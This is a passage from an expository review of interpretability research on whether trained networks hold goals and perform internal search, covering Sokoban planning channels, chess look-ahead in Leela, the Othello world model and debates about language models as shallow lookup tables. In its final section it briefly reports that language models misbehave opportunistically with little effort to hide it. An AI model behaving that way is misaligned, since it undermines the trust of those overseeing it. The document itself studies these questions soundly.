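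Observing the system in several environments narrows the range. If the system learns that something about the patients has changed but not what, the range is always −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair if the system expects the same result for a person as it would if that person had belonged to another group. They prove that no record of behaviour, however long, can show that a system *doesn't* intend to be fair in this sense.

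The analysis assumes that the system tries to maximise something, at least approximately. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind, and it excludes the robot that wants to go right but chooses the worst option.

### Looking for the goal inside

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the details of an agent's algorithm may show what its goals are when its behaviour can't. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

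If Alice were a program, one could check by reading the code, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. One version would estimate its chance of winning from the cards and call if the chance is above one half. The other would estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is *below* one half. The parts of a trained neural network don't come with names, so researchers have to find out by experiment what each part responds to and what it does.

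*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes such an experiment on a network that finds its way to a piece of cheese in a maze. The researchers identified 11 *channels*, sets of internal activations laid out like a map, that seemed to track the position of the cheese. Without moving the cheese, they edited these activations to point to a different square and measured how likely the network was to take the path to that square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese redirected the network more reliably than either edit, so the researchers concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found.

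This is better evidence of a goal than anything in the network's behaviour, because the experimenters changed something inside it and its destination changed. The coin-tossing robot has nothing that would respond to such an edit. But the experiment doesn't quite show that the network represents its goal. If someone edits the charger-hunting robot's memory so that it records the charger as being in the study, the robot will go to the study, but its goal will still be to find the charger. The cheese channels may likewise only record where the cheese is, while the tendency to approach it is built into the rest of the network. To change the goal itself, an experimenter would have to make the network seek something other than cheese while it still correctly registered where the cheese was.

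## Search and planning inside trained networks

No theorem covered so far shows that a competent agent must search over plans. The evidence that some agents do comes from studying the internals of trained networks. Most of these networks solve puzzles or play board games, where it is easy to check whether a plan works.

### Reading an activation and changing it

Suppose a game-playing network stores two activations, 0.4 and 0.1, for one square of the board. A researcher wants to know whether they record that a box will leave that square to the right, or that no box will ever leave it. A *linear probe* has a list of weights for each possible answer. For each answer, it multiplies the weights by the activations and adds up the results, then outputs the answer with the highest total. If the weights are (1, 0) for "right" and (0, 1) for "never", the totals are 0.4 and 0.1, so the probe outputs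 "right". The researcher finds the weights by fitting them to thousands of recorded examples.

A probe can succeed by computing the answer itself, so careful researchers fit the same kind of probe to the raw board, or to an untrained network, and compare the results. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, as the counting network in the first section demonstrated.

An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher might add the weights for "never" to the activations, changing them to 0.4 and 1.1, and let the network continue. If the network uses the information, it should now act as though no box will leave the square. Other interventions set activations to zero (*ablation*) or replace them with activations from a run on a different input (*patching*).

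### A Sokoban player trained without a model

The most detailed evidence of search comes from networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such puzzles called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version in these studies has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. Before every move, the network runs three rounds of calculation, called *ticks*, updating each square mostly from the squares around it. Its training is model-free.

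In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC for 250 million moves on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For each square, they fitted probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to both. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, yet it did far better than probes fitted to the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store these facts square by square.

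When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent first formed a direct route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box would go to which target.

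To test whether these routes guide the agent, the researchers built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels the agent had to walk the route, and in the other 200 it had to push a box along it. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

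| Layer changed | Agent's walk, fitted weights | Agent's walk, random weights | Box's path, fitted weights | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights diverted the agent surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets. The fitted weights still did much better in every layer, and the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour.

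### How the plan grows and gets revised

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a DRC that plays on 10×10 boards. They could read the plan from individual channels without probes. Each channel holds one number for every square, and one channel might be high wherever a box will be pushed right. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*, which hold the plan. Erasing the state these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%.

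Because the plan is easy to read, the researchers could look for the connections that build it. Suppose a box stands in a corridor, three squares to the left of a target. In simplified form, the network first activates the "push right" channel at the box's square and at the square just before the target. Other connections then extend the plan one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two parts meet. The connections that let a route turn a corner are weaker, so the plan goes straight unless something is in the way.

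The network puts negative values at walls and other obstacles. If a route runs into one, the same connections that extended the route carry the negative value back along it and erase its last few steps. A different route can then replace it. This works like backtracking in an ordinary search program, although no separate part of the network controls it.

Two routes can also stay active until they compete for the same box. The channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so whichever is slightly stronger soon dominates. In a level made with two equally good routes, the researchers cut the suppressing connections between the two directions, and both routes stayed active.

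This mechanism helps explain why the agent benefits from time to think. The routes grow only a few squares per tick, so more ticks allow longer routes and more corrections. Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and found that its stored plan predicted its later actions increasingly well. During training, the agent became able to solve more levels with extra time as the stored plans emerged. Taufeeque and colleagues report that feeding a DRC the first view of the board ten times raises its solve rate by 4.7%. A fixed rule that maps each board to a move would not benefit from seeing the same board repeatedly.

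The agent also prefers short routes because of the way routes grow, without calculating their length. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 during training, but the path channels don't record this penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

This is search by most definitions, including the one in the first section. The network holds several possible routes, discards those that fail and selects among the rest. It also has part of a transition model, because its connections place activation on the square a push would lead to and block impossible moves. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Whether that label fits depends on what counts as a represented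 goal.

The evidence that search was *needed* is much weaker. Erasing the plan damages this network, but another network might solve the same levels without one. The DRC's design also makes this kind of search easy to learn, because its memory is shaped like the board and its repeated local updates are well suited to spreading a route from square to square. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban player with a more standard design and in a DRC that plays a version of Pac-Man, which suggests that the result isn't limited to one network. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

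### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder case because the opponent also moves. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network that suggests promising moves with a separate search program that explores what might follow. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network processes a position once and outputs a probability for every legal move. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

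"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it failed, in order to select positions that call for thinking ahead. About 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles qualified. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate. The paper tests whether Leela represents the rook's move, two turns ahead, when it chooses the knight's move.

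The researchers made a small change to each position that should alter the best move, such as removing a piece. They then patched activations from the altered position into a run on the original, one square at a time. Patching the square where the rook will land had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, patching the landing square of the player's next move lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by as much as a drop in its probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no such role in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

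One component of the network often copies information from the later move's landing square to the first move's, using a table of numbers that sets how much each square draws on each other square. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single one of the network's roughly 1.5 million such numbers to zero reduced the correct move's probability by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe could read off the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

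Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead and distinguish it from search. They tested whether the network follows one line of play, not whether it compares several. They also chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely to matter, so their results don't show how often the network uses it.

Later studies give more evidence that the network does something like search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the player's moves up to the seventh in the sequence, counting both sides' moves, although the seventh was hard to read. Cruz also reports that in positions with two good lines, disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Probes could partly read the opponent's replies, but patching showed no significant direct role for them, which is puzzling because a search program would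 normally have to consider them.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network's calculation into thousands of small features and listed the 100 that mattered most for each candidate move. The lists for the network's top two moves overlapped by 7% on average, and by 1.6% when the network strongly favoured one of them. So the network seems to assess its candidates largely in parallel. Part of this separation may come from the network's design, which calculates each move's final score from that move's start and end squares.

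Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded the move that Leela would play if its calculation stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move but the final layer chose another. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker. The later layers apparently replaced bold moves, often sacrifices, with safer ones. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

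This counts against the claim from the first section that agent-like structure guarantees agent-like behaviour. The network worked out the right move but didn't play it. Someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have wrongly expected it to play that move.

### Strong chess without a search program

Chess also shows how far a system can get without explicit search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters to imitate the judgements of Stockfish 16, a chess engine that does search. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in about 530 million positions, which produced 15.3 billion training examples. To play, the network estimates the value of each legal move and picks the one with the highest value. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against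 people on Lichess. Memorisation can't explain this result, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before.

The researchers also made their network play a tournament against other engines, with and without search.

| Player | Tournament rating without search | Tournament rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | Not tested |
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network | 1777 | 2470 |
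| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network | 2292 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, as used to label the training positions | Not tested | 2711 |

These ratings are on a different scale from the ratings against people. Search adds 566 points to Leela's rating, which under the usual rating formula means taking about 96% of the points in a match against Leela without search. A network can play grandmaster-level blitz without a search program, but adding one makes it much stronger. Developers still combine networks with search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network that plays strongly without search, and reports that versions of Leela that include it have won elite computer tournaments in which Stockfish also played.

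Ruoss and colleagues' network may still search internally when it plays. Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles Leela in design and strength, so it may have learned look-ahead too. Search also took place before the network played any games, when Stockfish searched to label the training positions, which would have taken about 8,900 days on one processor. That earlier search fits Garrabrant's widened version of the agent-structure conjecture, in which the agent-like part may be in a system's causal history.

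*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the network's play falls towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row but keeps nearly all the rules. A program that searched using only the rules would be much less affected. This suggests that much of the network's skill comes from patterns in ordinary chess, whether or not it also looks ahead.

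### The Othello network

Earlier work looked for a world model rather than search. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board. Probes could still recover the contents of each square from the network's activations. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network's predicted moves changed to match the edited position. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in the same year that linear probes were enough to recover the board. The result became a standard example of a network that learns more than surface patterns in its data.

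The Othello network's internal board is a state representation. To keep it up to date, the network must also work out which discs each move flips. But the board probes don't show that it can predict the results of moves that nobody has played, and its training didn't reward comparing them, since its task was to predict legal moves rather than to win. Jenner and colleagues therefore describe the Othello work as separate from theirs. Leela receives the current board as input and has to work out what might happen next.

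### Predicting well without the underlying law

A network can also predict accurately without learning the rules behind its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests for this with an *inductive bias probe*, which, unlike the probes above, doesn't look at activations. The researchers take a network that has learned to predict some kind of data, train it a little further on many small invented tasks that follow the supposed rules, and check how it fills in cases it hasn't seen. For example, if two different histories lead to the same position, a network that had learned the rules should tend to treat them alike in a new task.

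Networks trained on planetary orbits predicted those orbits well. When researchers gave them new physics tasks, however, the networks did not apply Newton's laws and seemed to rely on rules of thumb specific to each task.

This result doesn't contradict the theorems that recover a world model from an agent's choices, because those theorems require competence across a wide range of goals, and predicting orbits is a single task. But it means that accurate prediction on the original task is poor evidence that a network has learned the law. The test also measures what a network learns easily, so a network might fail it despite representing some of the right quantities.

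### Language models as lookup tables

Language models can do much more than networks trained to play Sokoban, but researchers know less about how they work. A LessWrong post of March 2026, *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, argues that they are capable without having the structure of an agent. In 2019 its author expected systems this capable to be ruthless optimisers, which today's models don't seem to be. The post suggests that a language model is a huge collection of small, overlapping circuits, that each does a limited amount of step-by-step calculation, and that quick pattern matching selects which ones to use.

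This is a lookup table only in a loose sense, because its entries are small programs that calculate their outputs. The argument that a table of every possible history would be too large therefore doesn't apply to it.

The author's evidence is mostly informal. When language models work on a hard problem, they seem to try one strategy after another and rarely use the details of a failure to build a more complicated plan. Their misbehaviour also looks opportunistic, and they seem to make little effort to hide it or fit it into a larger scheme. The author argues that, if this is right, safety training could check the circuits more or less one by one and remove the bad ones.

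Several readers accepted the post's description but not its conclusions. One pointed out that shallow circuits can be combined into almost any program, so we may learn little about the whole by checking each piece. The post treats a model's written words as a narrow bottleneck, since each carries only about ten bits to the next step. Others replied that a model can also draw on its internal activations from earlier words, which carry far more. Another reader observed that people also rely mostly on rules of thumb and can still reason.

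A related essay, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), proposes that a language model can do a task if and only if it closely resembles something in its training data. The theory implies that rare tasks, such as playing "chmess" (chess with slightly changed rules), should trouble models more than they trouble people. But unless someone defines similarity in advance, the theory can explain any success after the fact. Confirming the theory also wouldn't show that language models don't search, because it is about behaviour, and a network could search extensively inside and still fail on unfamiliar tasks.

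Imitating a model's outputs with simple rules doesn't settle the matter either. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* shows that rules based on short runs of words match up to 79% of a model's top predictions on a collection of children's stories. The paper calls this a description of the predictions rather than an explanation, because the rules don't show in advance which of them will apply or why.

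Direct evidence about mechanisms is mixed. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, which found that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb instead of a general method. But Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, activates possible rhyming words before it starts the line of verse that will end with one of them. Suppressing the chosen word made the model write a different line. This is a modest form of planning, with more than one candidate ending active. Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations from this work hold only for the prompts studied, whereas their account of the Sokoban player comes from its weights and so applies to every level.

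Language models can also search by writing text over many forward passes. A model that writes down an attempt, detects that it fails and tries something else is comparing plans, even if each step uses only shallow circuits. Trying one strategy after another, which the March post offers as evidence against agent structure, is a crude form of search. The post concedes that long written reasoning allows far more step-by-step calculation, but leaves open how that affects the theory. If the theory is right about the circuits, an observer who looked only inside the network would miss much of the search, which would be in the text.
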